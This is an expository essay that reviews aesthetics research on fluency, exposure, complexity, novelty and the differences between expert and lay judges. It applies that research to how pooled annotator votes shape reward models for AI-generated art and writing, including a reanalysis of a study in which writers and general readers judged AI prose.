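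The choice of bad art can also make the test circular. While planning follow-up experiments, Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan's deliberately crude paintings as bad art, but dropped them after starting to like them. If researchers remove paintings from the "bad" group because they improve with exposure, they can't use that group to test whether bad art gets worse with exposure. This doesn't affect the Kinkade result, because the researchers chose him beforehand based on his critical reputation.

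Other experiments make a fall in liking plausible but don't settle whether artistic quality caused it. In *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable* (2018), Pestonji-Dixon and Graf report that 115 people rated unpleasant pictures as more repulsive after subliminal exposure to them. Reber and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this result. A blurred photograph of a rotting carcass becomes easier to see after several viewings, which is pleasant, but the viewer also sees more clearly that it shows a rotting carcass. Perhaps something similar happens when a viewer gradually notices how sugary a Kinkade painting is.

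Boredom could also explain why liking for Kinkade's paintings fell after only four or five exposures, but it would have had to set in unusually early. Van den Bergh and Vrana found that liking rose over the first nine exposures. By 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice and fallen if it was obvious.

### Pleasure first, interest later

Graf and Landwehr (2017) note in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* that many studies trace preference to ease of processing, while others trace it to difficulty. They explain the conflict by separating pleasure from interest, which a single rating of "liking" mixes together. In their model, an object that is easy to process gives immediate pleasure. If the viewer then chooses to engage further, interest comes from overcoming difficulty. An object with nothing left to work out becomes boring, and one that never becomes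 clearer stays confusing. Ball et al. propose a similar two-stage account for abstract art, in which a quick default reaction may be changed by slower thinking.

On this view, a reader can prefer one poem on a first reading and another on a second without being mistaken either time. The rhyming poem about rain from the first section may give more pleasure at once, while the strange one may hold more interest for a reader who stays with it. However, rereading does not always make a difficult poem interesting, and many will remain difficult.

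In a later review, *Fluency shapes evaluations*, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that the value of ease depends on what the judge knows, expects and wants. People who don't know two faces tend to prefer a blend of them to either original, but people who know both faces well prefer the originals and find the blend harder to process. The task also matters, since people like an androgynous face when they only have to detect that it is a face, but like it less when they have to classify it as male or female.

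People's beliefs about difficulty can even reverse its effect. Winkielman and Schwarz asked some people to recall four neutral childhood events, which is easy, and others to recall twelve, which is hard. When the researchers suggested that a childhood is hard to remember if nothing bad happened in it, those who struggled rated their childhoods as happier. Similarly, someone who believes that serious poetry should be hard might mark down a clear poem.

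Goals have similar effects. Hansen and Topolinski found that people preferred unusual patterns to typical ones only after a task that put them in an exploratory frame of mind. Winkielman and colleagues argue more generally that people like easy processing when they want a definite answer but may prefer difficulty when they enjoy uncertainty, as when they choose to watch an ambiguous film.

### What this predicts for annotators

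An annotator usually has to give a definite answer about an output that someone else asked for, then move on to the next pair. According to the 2025 account, ease of processing should matter a lot under these conditions. Reber and colleagues also expected people to rely more on an initial feeling of ease when they had little motivation to think hard, though they presented this as an untested conjecture. People who seek out poems for themselves are more likely to be in the mood to explore, so the same person might vote differently at work and at home.

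When annotators judge each output only once, they have no chance to come to like an unfamiliar style or to tire of a sugary one. Judging once also favors styles they had seen before they began the job.

The most direct evidence on judging time comes from Reber and Schwarz, who showed people circles that contrasted strongly or weakly with their background, for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. People preferred strong contrast at the short durations, but at 10 seconds contrast made no difference. More time removed the preference without reversing it, so slower judging might produce more ties between easy and difficult works rather than wins for the difficult ones.

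This result supports the worry about pictures that annotators judge in a few seconds. It provides little evidence about poems and stories, which take longer than ten seconds to read. Easy wording and familiar ideas could keep feeling pleasant throughout a reading. None of these experiments varied how long people spent with a text, so we can only guess how judging time affects judgments of writing.

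Asking annotators to think harder may not improve their votes. Wilson and colleagues had people choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to explain their preferences first. Those who gave explanations later got less pleasure from their posters than those who followed their gut feeling. This is close to the test needed in the earlier example of shop televisions, since it compares what people choose with what they enjoy after living with it. The result is evidence against requiring a written justification for every vote, but it doesn't show whether a longer or second look would help.

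### Whether a liking for ease is a bias

In some of these experiments, though not all, liking what is easy to process is a bias. The word "key" gives no information about the quality of a picture of a lock, so rating the picture higher after seeing the word is an error. It is also an error to prefer an image because it loaded first or followed something similar.

Ease that comes from the work itself is different because it can be part of what makes the work good. A good explanation is easier to follow than a bad one. Metre and rhyme help a reader take in a poem and are part of its pleasure. Rhyme can also mislead, since McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people were more likely to believe a saying when it rhymed. This is a bias when people judge whether a saying is true, but rhyme is relevant evidence of how pleasant a line sounds.

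Whether a preference for ease counts as bias therefore depends on what the developer wanted to know. Reber and colleagues define beauty as immediate pleasure and separate it from artistic value, which a work can have without pleasing anyone at first sight. A preference for ease is part of the correct answer if the developer wants to know which picture people enjoy at a glance. The same votes may be biased as a measure of which picture is better work or which one people will still enjoy next month, and the Kinkade experiment gives some reason to think so. The later finding that annotators favor typical text raises the same issue, because some typical sentences are also clear.

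Ease of processing also varies between people, because it depends partly on perceptual processes they share and partly on what each person has seen, heard or studied. When nearly all annotators have grown up with the same pictures, their liking for the familiar acts as a shared bias. Annotators who have spent years with free jazz or experimental verse find different things easy, and the others outvote them even though no one has misjudged anything.

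What people find easy to process also changes. Reber and colleagues note that Western composers introduced more complex musical intervals gradually, and that reluctant audiences came to accept them, perhaps because repeated listening made the intervals easier to process. A pooled reward learned from the first audiences' preferences would have scored those intervals low. A generator trained on that reward would rarely have produced them, so later listeners would have had few chances to get used to them.

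## Experiments on complexity and novelty

Listeners who get used to a difficult interval may later get bored with it. Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist who revived empirical aesthetics, tried to explain both changes with one curve, shaped like an upside-down U. He claimed that liking rises with complexity and novelty up to a point and then falls.

Whether this curve describes individual people or only their average matters for pooling, because a peak in the average could be another compromise that few people like best.

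### Berlyne's arousal theory

Berlyne's explanation depended on arousal, or alertness. As Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Berlyne Revisited*, a new, complex or uncertain object raises the viewer's arousal. Pleasure increases with arousal up to a moderate level, then falls. Berlyne attributed this pattern to interacting arousal systems in the brain.

Later research supports the link between complexity and arousal better than it supports the curve for liking. People report more arousal when they see or hear something more complex, even in studies where their liking didn't follow the curve. But neurophysiologists have not confirmed the kind of arousal Berlyne had in mind. Liking sometimes rises steadily with complexity, sometimes falls steadily, and sometimes does neither.

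Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, defend the curve. Of 57 music studies spanning 115 years, they judged 50 compatible with it, five mixed and two incompatible. However, they also count results that match only a segment of the curve as compatible, so a steady rise can count as its left side and a steady fall as its right. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty* adds that nobody can determine where the peak will be. Unless the peak's location is known in advance, almost any result except a dip in the middle would fit.

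How ratings change with complexity also depends on what researchers ask. Marin and colleagues had 206 women look at pictures and 77 women listen to music, and each person rated only one of beauty, pleasantness or liking. After the researchers corrected for familiarity, more complex paintings were rated slightly more beautiful (a correlation of 0.26), slightly less pleasant (−0.16) and neither more nor less liked. For music, beauty peaked at intermediate complexity, pleasantness fell with complexity, and liking rose. Two developers who asked raters for the "more beautiful" and the "more pleasant" painting could therefore end up with reward models that score complexity in opposite directions.

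### Opposite tastes behind one curve

*Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016) tested whether the curve could result from averaging. Thirty people, mostly in their early twenties, looked at 144 computer-generated gray patterns. Each pattern filled a square with up to 5,000 circles, hexagons, squares or triangles of decreasing size. People saw each pattern for one second and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9. They then went through the patterns again and rated how complex each one was. The complexity ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with an objective measure, the size of the compressed image file.

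Average liking across all thirty people formed an upside-down U as complexity increased. The researchers then used k-means clustering to group people with similar liking ratings. They tried two to eight groups, and two separated people best. As complexity rose, average liking fell in the group of 20 (−0.79) and rose in the group of 10 (0.87). Both groups gave similar complexity ratings, so they differed in taste rather than in how complex the patterns looked to them. In pairwise votes, the 20 people who preferred simpler patterns would outvote the 10 who preferred more complex ones.

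Two opposite straight lines can't produce a curve by themselves, however, because straight lines always average to another straight line. In the researchers' two-group model, one standard deviation of extra complexity lowers liking by 0.29 standard deviations in the larger group and raises it by 0.43 in the smaller one. Across all thirty people, liking falls by only 0.05 on average because the opposite tastes nearly cancel out. The hump must come from bends within the groups. For example, people who like simplicity might turn against only the most complex patterns. Such bends determine whether averaging ratings leads to a compromise, as it did in the three-image example.

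Clustering always returns groups, and the researchers never compared two groups with one. If people's tastes ranged continuously from strong dislike of complexity to strong liking, the algorithm would still split the range in two and produce opposite averages. The two-group model fitted the ratings better than a single curve did, but the researchers had formed the groups from those same ratings, so this isn't an independent test. Still, random noise is unlikely to line up so well with complexity, so some of these people very probably did have opposite tastes. They may have been two types of people or the two ends of one range. The distinction doesn't matter for anyone the majority outvotes, but a developer who built one reward for each "type" could serve people in the middle badly.

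Nobody rated their liking for the patterns again on another day, so the study can't show that the ten people's taste was stable. Gray shapes are also very different from paintings and poems, which people like partly for their subject and meaning.

A liking for easily processed images explains the larger group's preferences but not the smaller group's. The ten people in the smaller group liked complex patterns after seeing each for only a second, when easy images should have had the greatest advantage. They took slightly longer than the others to decide how much they liked a pattern (1.80 seconds against 1.64) but not to judge its complexity, which may mean they engaged with the patterns a little more. At least in this experiment, the preference for simplicity looks like a majority taste rather than a bias shared by every judge.

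### Who likes complexity

Güçlütürk and van Lier (2019), in *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, repeated the analysis with data from 353 people who had rated 25 song excerpts online, each 15 seconds long. The excerpts ranged from country and rap to avant-garde classical, and 40 other people had rated their complexity. The listeners again divided best into two groups, but this time 190 tended to like the more complex songs and 163 the simpler ones. People who like complexity can therefore be the majority, and in this sample pairwise votes would tend to go against people who like simple songs.

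The paper presents this as another case of an upside-down U splitting into two groups, but the pooled ratings showed no significant curve. Listeners also agreed only weakly within the groups. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the two groups scored 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.10 for all listeners, so many things besides complexity must have divided them. Genre is also hard to separate from complexity, because someone who dislikes jazz and classical music will seem to dislike complex songs. However, the algorithm grouped listeners using only their liking ratings, so the method did not guarantee that the groups would differ on complexity, which other people had judged.

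Güçlütürk and van Lier also describe work by Spehar and colleagues on fractal-like images, in which viewers fell into four groups. As the images changed along one visual scale, liking rose in one group, fell in another, peaked in the middle in a third, and followed no pattern in the last. Some people seem to like the middle best, as Berlyne thought.

The people who liked complex songs were younger on average (31 against 37), and 65 percent of the men were in this group, compared with only 47 percent of the women. But a model that combined age, gender and measures of thinking style classified only 64 percent of people correctly, compared with 54 percent for always guessing the larger group. A developer who knew only these facts about annotators could predict little about their taste.

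Personality doesn't predict taste much better. Güçlütürk and colleagues cite research linking a preference for complex art to frequent gallery visits and to openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about art and ideas. These links accounted for only a limited part of the variation, and studies of rectangles and musical harmony found no link between taste and personality. Complex art is not always unusual, so this is only indirect evidence that open people like unusual work. Training may also matter, since Witek, Matthews and colleagues found in *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* that the two groups respond differently to complex chords. If annotators are less open than the public, a pooled reward might lean slightly against complex work, but asking people what they like would be a much better way to learn their tastes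 than giving them a personality questionnaire.

### Most advanced, yet acceptable

The designer Raymond Loewy's rule was that a product should look "most advanced, yet acceptable". *Design aesthetics* (Hekkert, 2006) describes experiments that tested this rule with telephones, teakettles, cars and other products. People rated how typical, novel and attractive each design was.

Novel designs tend to be less typical, so each quality can mask the other's appeal. Wozniak (2012), who summarized the experiments, reports that neither quality alone correlated significantly with liking for sanders, telephones or teakettles. When the researchers held either one constant, people preferred products with more of the other, and the correlation with liking exceeded 0.75. In a later experiment with 14 telephones, the two qualities together explained 56 percent of the differences in liking. A preference for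 typical things, as in the dot-pattern experiments, is therefore compatible with a taste for novelty.

In one experiment, Hekkert and two colleagues compared 11 design students who knew a lot about cars with 11 who didn't. They found no difference in how the two groups weighed novelty against typicality, though with groups this small they could easily have missed one.

The best balance of typicality and novelty seems to depend on the product. In *Categorization and Aesthetic Preference*, Chen, Whitfield and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people about furniture. Typicality predicted liking better for kinds of furniture with few subtypes, and novelty mattered more for kinds with many. In *Practical research on the boundaries of MAYA design principles with ceramic products*, Wu, Yahaya and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern among 200 people who rated ceramic vases, which have few subtypes,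 and ceramic lights, which have many. But vases and lights differ in other ways too, so the number of subtypes may not be the cause. Novel designs in this study were also slightly more typical. Wu and colleagues suggest that a lamp can be both typical and novel if it has an ordinary shape and an unusual material.

Poems and pictures come in many kinds, so if the pattern holds for them, novelty should matter a lot. Neither study tested this.

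Hekkert expects people to differ about the best balance, because how original or typical something looks to them, and how easily they process it, depends on what they have already seen.

### New paintings against a familiar one

In *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference*, Song, Kwak and Kim (2021) controlled part of what people had seen. Twenty-one people without formal art training chose between two paintings 15 times in a row. One painting stayed the same, and the other was new each time. They did this with simple and complex portraits, landscapes and abstract paintings.

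From the fourth choice onwards, participants tended to prefer the familiar painting when it was a simple portrait. They preferred the new one among complex landscapes and among abstract paintings, whether simple or complex. Complex portraits and simple landscapes produced no clear preference. Eye tracking showed that participants generally looked more often at the new painting, even among the simple portraits, where they preferred the familiar one.

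Among the simple abstract paintings, people with less experience of art more strongly preferred new ones (a correlation of −0.50). This could easily be chance, because the study had so few people and found no significant correlation for the other five kinds of painting.

### What a single pair leaves out

Suppose a generator writes a thousand poems about rain, and nearly all of them end with a child at a window. A different annotator compares each poem with a rival, so each annotator sees the window ending for the first time, and most like it. The dataset then records hundreds of sincere preferences for that ending, even though someone who had read fifty of the poems might be tired of it.

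A reader's liking for a poem depends partly on what that reader has already read, but an ordinary reward model scores each poem y as r(y), with no information about the reader's past. The total score for a collection of n poems is then

$$r(y_1) + r(y_2) + \dots + r(y_n)$$

Repeating the highest-scoring poem n times maximizes this total, because no term in the sum decreases when two poems are alike.

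Annotators who judge hundreds of pairs do see the window repeatedly, and they may start voting against poems that use it. But the reward model has no information about which votes came late. It combines them with the early ones and gives every window poem a somewhat lower score, even for a reader who has never seen one, because a single score can't reflect how many such poems a reader has already seen.

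This problem is closest to a shared bias, because every vote leaves out the same information and more votes would not supply it. It can arise without any disagreement, since even one person choosing between poems a pair at a time could fill a book with poems they wouldn't enjoy reading together. The problem matters more because AI outputs tend to resemble one another.

### Judging again after repetition

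In *When the Others Matter*, Gerger, Leder and colleagues (2011) tested how repeated judging and the other designs in the set affect liking for innovative designs. Twenty-seven students rated 18 car interiors, half conventional and half innovative, for attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. They then rated every interior on 25 other scales, such as "elegant" and "cluttered", before rating attractiveness again. Another 54 students did the same, but each saw only conventional or only innovative interiors.

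| What students saw | Interior | First rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Conventional | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| Both kinds | Innovative | 2.90 | 3.75 |
| One kind only | Conventional | 2.96 | 3.60 |
| One kind only | Innovative | 3.26 | 3.77 |

Students who saw both kinds of interior preferred the conventional ones at first and the innovative ones by the end. A developer who collected only their first ratings would have recorded the reverse of their final preference. Among students who saw only one kind, liking rose by similar amounts whichever kind they saw, so the larger gain for innovative designs seems to require a contrast with conventional ones.

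A third, shorter experiment again mixed innovative and conventional interiors. The innovative ones were rated almost the same as the conventional ones at first (3.06 against 3.15) and much higher by the end (4.98 against 3.47). The late gain is therefore better established than the early rejection. Rating something on many scales also takes far more attention than seeing it again. An annotator who compares an unusual output with a conventional one sees the contrast, but usually rates them only once.

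Repetition can also lower liking, as it did for the Kinkade paintings. Gerger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bornstein and others repeatedly showed people a mix of optical illusions and simple line drawings. Liking rose for the illusions but not for the drawings. Ratings of both also declined after repetition, which the researchers interpreted as boredom.

Experiments with music have found less boredom. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) reports the result in its title. In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert played five pieces to 94 people ten times each over three weeks, and liking rose steadily with familiarity. But in *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert note that in a few studies of extreme music, ratings stayed close to the minimum however often people heard it.

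Ten hearings in three weeks is few compared with the number of works a daily user of an AI generator might see. These music experiments also repeated the same pieces, whereas a generator more often makes new works in the same style, so the experiments did not measure how quickly people tire of a style when every example is new.

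## Comparisons of expert and lay judges

Experts judge art differently from other people, but the differences are less regular than one might expect from years of training, given that ten hearings of a piece can change how much people like it. Training matters for a pooled reward only if it changes which of two works a person would choose, so an expert who likes everything slightly more than a novice does will still cast the same votes.

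### Abstract paintings

Van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015), in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, found a general difference of this kind. Their 20 experts were artists, museum workers, and art teachers or students, and their 40 novices had no particular background in art. Everyone saw abstract works and portraits from an Italian museum on a screen for two seconds each, then rated them on scales from 1 to 7. The experts gave higher average ratings for beauty (4.3 against 3.8) and for liking (4.1 against 3.6), defined as how much they would want the work in their home. The gap in liking was not significantly larger for abstract works than for portraits, and the groups did not differ significantly in how happy or excited the works made them feel.

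These averages therefore give no reason to expect experts to vote differently from novices when choosing between an abstract work and a portrait. The two groups may still have ranked individual abstract works differently, which group averages can't show.

Some older studies found that experts and novices differ over abstraction. Van Paasschen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers digitally degraded figurative pictures to make them more abstract. Novices and graphic design students preferred the recognizable versions, but art experts showed no such preference. In a study by Pihko and colleagues, novices reacted more negatively than experts to the more abstract paintings.

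In these studies, experts didn't share the novices' dislike of abstract pictures, but they didn't prefer them to figurative ones either. If novices prefer figurative pictures and experts are evenly split, recruiting more experts narrows the figurative lead but can't reverse it, however many are added.

A developer might brief ordinary annotators in the hope of gaining some of the benefits of expertise. Van Paasschen and colleagues tested this kind of briefing a few days later, when the same people rated works in the museum itself. Half the novices first watched a 30-minute video about the styles and history of the art on show. Their ratings for beauty and liking fell between those of the experts and those of the other novices, and did not differ significantly from either group's.

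The paper nevertheless reports a small effect of training, although the direct comparison between groups found no significant difference. Experts and untrained novices liked the works significantly less in the museum than on the screen, while the trained novices' liking did not fall significantly. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the groups differ. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it offers little support for the idea that half an hour of instruction can substitute for years of practice.

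### Complex chords

In their chord experiment, Witek and colleagues did find a difference that could change votes. They compared 25 musicians, who had more than eight years of training and still practiced, with 24 people who had less than a year of training. Participants rated 20 piano chords from 1 to 5, with scrambled notes played in between so that the chords wouldn't seem to form a tune. The chords ranged from bare octaves, through plain major chords and major chords with added notes, to harsh dissonances.

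| Change in liking, in rating points | Non-musicians | Musicians |
|---|---|---|
| From octaves to plain major chords | +0.59 | +1.20 |
| From plain major chords to chords with added notes | −0.41 | +0.21 |
| From chords with added notes to harsh dissonances | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The groups disagree in the middle row. Non-musicians clearly preferred the plain chords, while musicians liked the richer ones at least as much (they rated them 0.21 higher, which could be due to chance). A developer who averaged everyone's ratings would find the richer chords ahead only if musicians made up at least about two-thirds of the listeners. In the last row, the groups agree almost exactly. Musicians tolerated more complexity, but their liking also fell by a full point when the chords became harsh.

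People who already like rich harmony may be more likely to take up music and stick with it, so music lessons may not have caused the difference. Among the musicians, a preference for the richer chords was associated with openness to experience and with how actively they sought out music. Witek and colleagues also suggest that some musicians may have reported liking complex chords because such chords are valued in classical music and jazz.

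Other experiments have had mixed results. Lahdelma and Eerola found that musical training had no effect on which chords people preferred. Dellacherie and colleagues found that musicians rated dissonant piano music as more unpleasant than nonmusicians did, and work by Bigand and colleagues also suggests that expertise can strengthen a dislike of dissonance. A developer therefore can't predict how an annotator will vote on a dissonant piece from knowing only that the annotator is a musician.

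### Consistency and outside influence

Experts would be more useful as judges if they gave steadier answers than laypeople, but the evidence that they do depends on what they are asked to judge. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* (Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which people judged the complexity of artworks on two occasions, and experts were far more consistent than laypeople. In the paper's own experiment, which measured liking, laypeople were more consistent. Liking is less a matter of fact than complexity is.

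In one study, researchers showed 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings to 75 students of art history or design, whom they counted as experts, and to 72 psychology students. Everyone rated each painting after seeing it for a tenth of a second, then again with unlimited time. For paintings in their original colors, the two ratings correlated at 0.69 among the experts and 0.83 among the laypeople.

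This is weaker evidence of changeable taste than it looks. The correlations seem to rest on each person's average rating across the pictures. If so, they show whether people who rated generously the first time did so again, not whether they kept preferring the same pictures. People also viewed the pictures for very different lengths of time before the two ratings. An expert who changes a rating after a longer look may be using the extra time well, and the experts did spend longer than the lay judges on each picture and its questions (a median of 62 seconds against 45).

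Half the pictures each person saw had artificially strengthened colors. Laypeople liked these slightly more than the originals, by about 3 points out of 100, while experts liked both about equally and found the strengthened versions more confusing. As with the vivid televisions in the earlier example, the laypeople might have changed their minds after living with the more colorful pictures, but the experiment didn't test this. Reymond and colleagues cite another study in which people who knew more about art liked brightly colored kitsch less after half a second or six seconds than after a tenth of a second.

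Sponsorship gives a clearer case of bias. In an experiment that Reymond and colleagues summarize, money from a sponsor made laypeople judge paintings more favorably but influenced experts less. A sponsor's money has nothing to do with how good a painting is, so the experts were better at resisting an error that laypeople tended to share. But a developer could fix this problem more cheaply by hiding the sponsor's name than by hiring experts.

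### Writers and general readers judge AI prose

The experiments described so far used existing art or isolated chords. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest study covered here that compares how experts and other readers judge AI writing. The 28 experts came from leading US master's programs in creative writing. The 516 general readers were college-educated people born in the US or the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

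The expert judges also wrote the human passages. For each of 50 acclaimed authors, including Alice Munro and Salman Rushdie, three experts each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style, working from 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. Three experts, never including the writer, and 19 general readers then judged each pair of one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage in some comparisons, and in others they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style.

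In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often judges chose the AI passage.

| Question | AI writer | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Closer to the author's style | Instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
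| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

With instructions only, the two groups chose opposite winners for quality. The paper's headline figures for this result are odds ratios of 0.13 for experts and 1.82 for general readers, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. The statistical analysis enters every judgment twice, once for each passage. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, they choose the human one with probability 1 − p, and the odds ratio is

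$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The odds that a reader chose AI are therefore the square root of the reported figure. The square root of 0.13 is about 0.36, so experts chose AI 0.36 times for every time they chose the human passage, or in about 27 percent of cases. The square root of 1.82 is about 1.35, which gives 57 percent for general readers. The paper's win rates for each model average to the same numbers. Experts chose the human passages less than three times as often as the AI ones, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing among experts.

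### How many experts would change the result

If a developer had pooled these judgments of quality with one vote per person, AI would have won about 56 percent of the votes, because there were more than 18 general readers for every expert. In the study, each expert judged more pairs than each general reader did, and experts supplied 450 of the 3,300 judgments. Pooling those judgments gives AI 53 percent, so both methods produce a result that goes against the experts' preference.

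To find the share of expert judgments, s, that would produce a tie, set the pooled win rate to one half:

$$0.273\,s + 0.574\,(1 - s) = 0.5$$

Experts would need to supply about a quarter of all judgments before human writing won. But this is an average, and the three models differ widely.

| AI writer | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Expert share needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
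| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% | 1% |

General readers were almost evenly split over Gemini's passages, so a few experts would have turned the overall result against them. Experts disliked Claude's passages much less, so the overall result would have gone against those passages only if experts had made a clear majority of the judgments.

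Training on the pooled votes would widen the gap, as in the earlier examples. If a generator initially used both manners equally often, a 56 percent win rate and a KL weight of 0.1 would lead it to use the AI manner more than 90 percent of the time. If it were trained on the experts' votes alone, it would use the AI manner less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Most of the people who lose out in this example are general readers, not experts, so the losing side is much larger than a handful of creative-writing students. General readers chose the human passage in 43 percent of their judgments, and they made so many judgments that they cast almost four-fifths of all votes for human writing.

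All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have been released since, so these percentages may not hold for current AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. That is close to the 57 percent among their own general readers, but an overall figure doesn't show how experts voted. If experts dislike the prose of newer models less, the result would look more like the row for Claude, where it takes more experts to change the winner but each expert also objects less to the AI writing.

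### When both groups prefer the AI

Fine-tuning largely removed the experts' objections. Judging quality, they had chosen GPT-4o's passages 19 percent of the time, but they chose passages from the fine-tuned versions 58 percent of the time. The share for general readers rose from 62 to 70 percent. The second test covered only 30 of the 50 authors, so the comparison isn't exact. When both groups prefer the same side, changing the mix of experts and general readers can't change the winner.

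Further training on books, without any votes, removed much of the particular style that the experts had rejected, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to satisfy both groups. A reward model can only rank the outputs it receives. If every candidate passage is full of clichés, reweighting the votes will at best select the least clichéd one. A better set of candidates may include a passage that both groups like.

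The contest was not quite even, because the human writers had 20 sample passages to imitate, while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published. In one case, about a tenth of the words in the model's passage were part of phrases found in the author's books. A short imitation also tests little of what makes a novel good, such as its plot.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports what appear to be the same expert judgments, along with those of a smaller group of 131 lay judges, so it is not an independent replication. It counts the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual choices. By that count, experts preferred human writing 82.7 percent of the time when the models had only instructions, compared with 73 percent in individual choices. Taking the majority of three votes hid a good deal of dissent even among experts, and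 the same happens when developers keep only the majority's answer.

Experts and the smaller group of lay judges did not differ significantly after fine-tuning, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe the gap between them as shrinking. A gap remained with the larger lay group. Experts and lay judges came to agree on the winner, but they preferred it for quality at different rates, 58 against 70 percent.

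### Two profiles of reader

Lay judges and experts also gave different reasons for their judgments. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow, which fits the earlier evidence on processing fluency. One lay judge objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for long sentences. Experts wrote more (126 words on average, against 79 for lay judges) and more often discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery or the rhythm of particular lines.

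Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences without relying on what readers said about themselves. They combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each story they measured 17 features, such as sentence length, vocabulary variety and how much the mood changed. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

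Grouping readers by these contributions produced two profiles. In the first, mainly lay readers, the most useful features included sentence length, grammatical complexity, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. In the second, mainly critics and professional writers, they included the range of themes, rhetorical variety, sentence rhythm and changes of mood. Literature students fell into both groups. How predictable a text was to a language model mattered about equally in both profiles.

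None of the five datasets had both lay readers and experts judging the same texts, so the profiles are hard to interpret. Business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model, and preferred the AI's 58 percent of the time. One group of critics compared synopses by GPT-4 with those of the novelist Patricio Pron, and preferred the AI's 13 percent of the time. Another group of experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI's 2 percent of the time. Experts may be harder to please, but the human writing they read was also much better than what the students read.

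The same problem affects the features. If Pron's synopses vary more in mood than GPT-4's, and critics prefer Pron for any reason, then variation in mood will help predict their choices even if they don't care about it. The profiles could therefore partly reflect the datasets rather than the readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave both groups the same pairs and still found opposite preferences, so some of the difference must come from the readers.

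Weak human writing can't explain every lay preference for AI writing either. Marco and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which ordinary readers often preferred AI poems to poems by canonical authors such as Shakespeare.

### Why experts agree with each other

In the instructions-only condition, experts agreed with each other about quality much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers. If two people would agree half the time by chance, these values mean that two experts chose the same passage about 70 percent of the time and two general readers did so about 54 percent of the time.

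The figure for general readers may be low because they had firm but different tastes, because they found the passages about equally good, or because some were guessing. Repeat judgments would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study collected none. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the low figure, since the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and required a written justification for each choice.

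Agreement within a group can affect the pooled reward. Suppose a reliability-weighting method like those described earlier learned one nonnegative number for the experts and another for the general readers. If each choice is treated as independent, the best fit to these data would favor the experts' preference, although they supplied only 14 percent of the judgments. The experts' 73 to 27 split over 450 choices is stronger statistical evidence of a preference than the general readers' 57 to 43 split over 2,850. Whether favoring the experts' preference would improve the reward depends on why they agree.

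The experts might have recognized AI prose and marked it down. Software that detects AI writing flagged 97 percent of the passages that the models wrote from instructions alone, and experts were much less likely to choose passages with high detection scores. But the detector was so accurate that its score was almost the same as the label "AI", so this correlation mostly repeats the finding that experts rejected AI passages.

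Other results count against recognition as the main cause. Experts chose Claude's passages more than twice as often as GPT-4o's, so they were not rejecting all AI writing. After fine-tuning, when the software flagged only 3 percent of the AI passages, the experts' agreement about quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67. If that agreement had depended on spotting AI, it should have fallen. In interviews afterwards, several writers were shocked to learn that they had preferred AI passages, and one said, "I thought I had a better grasp of the ability to distinguish AI writing".

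Shared training is harder to rule out as a reason the experts agreed. Nearly all of them were students or graduates of the same kind of American writing program, and the human passages they judged were written by their fellow experts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recall two slogans that such programs have taught, "Show, don't tell" and, later, "Find your voice". The experts' written reasons often follow both. One expert faulted Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz for telling readers what to conclude, and two praised a passage from a fine-tuned model for its narrative voice. Judges who had learned different rules might have agreed just as strongly but preferred different passages.

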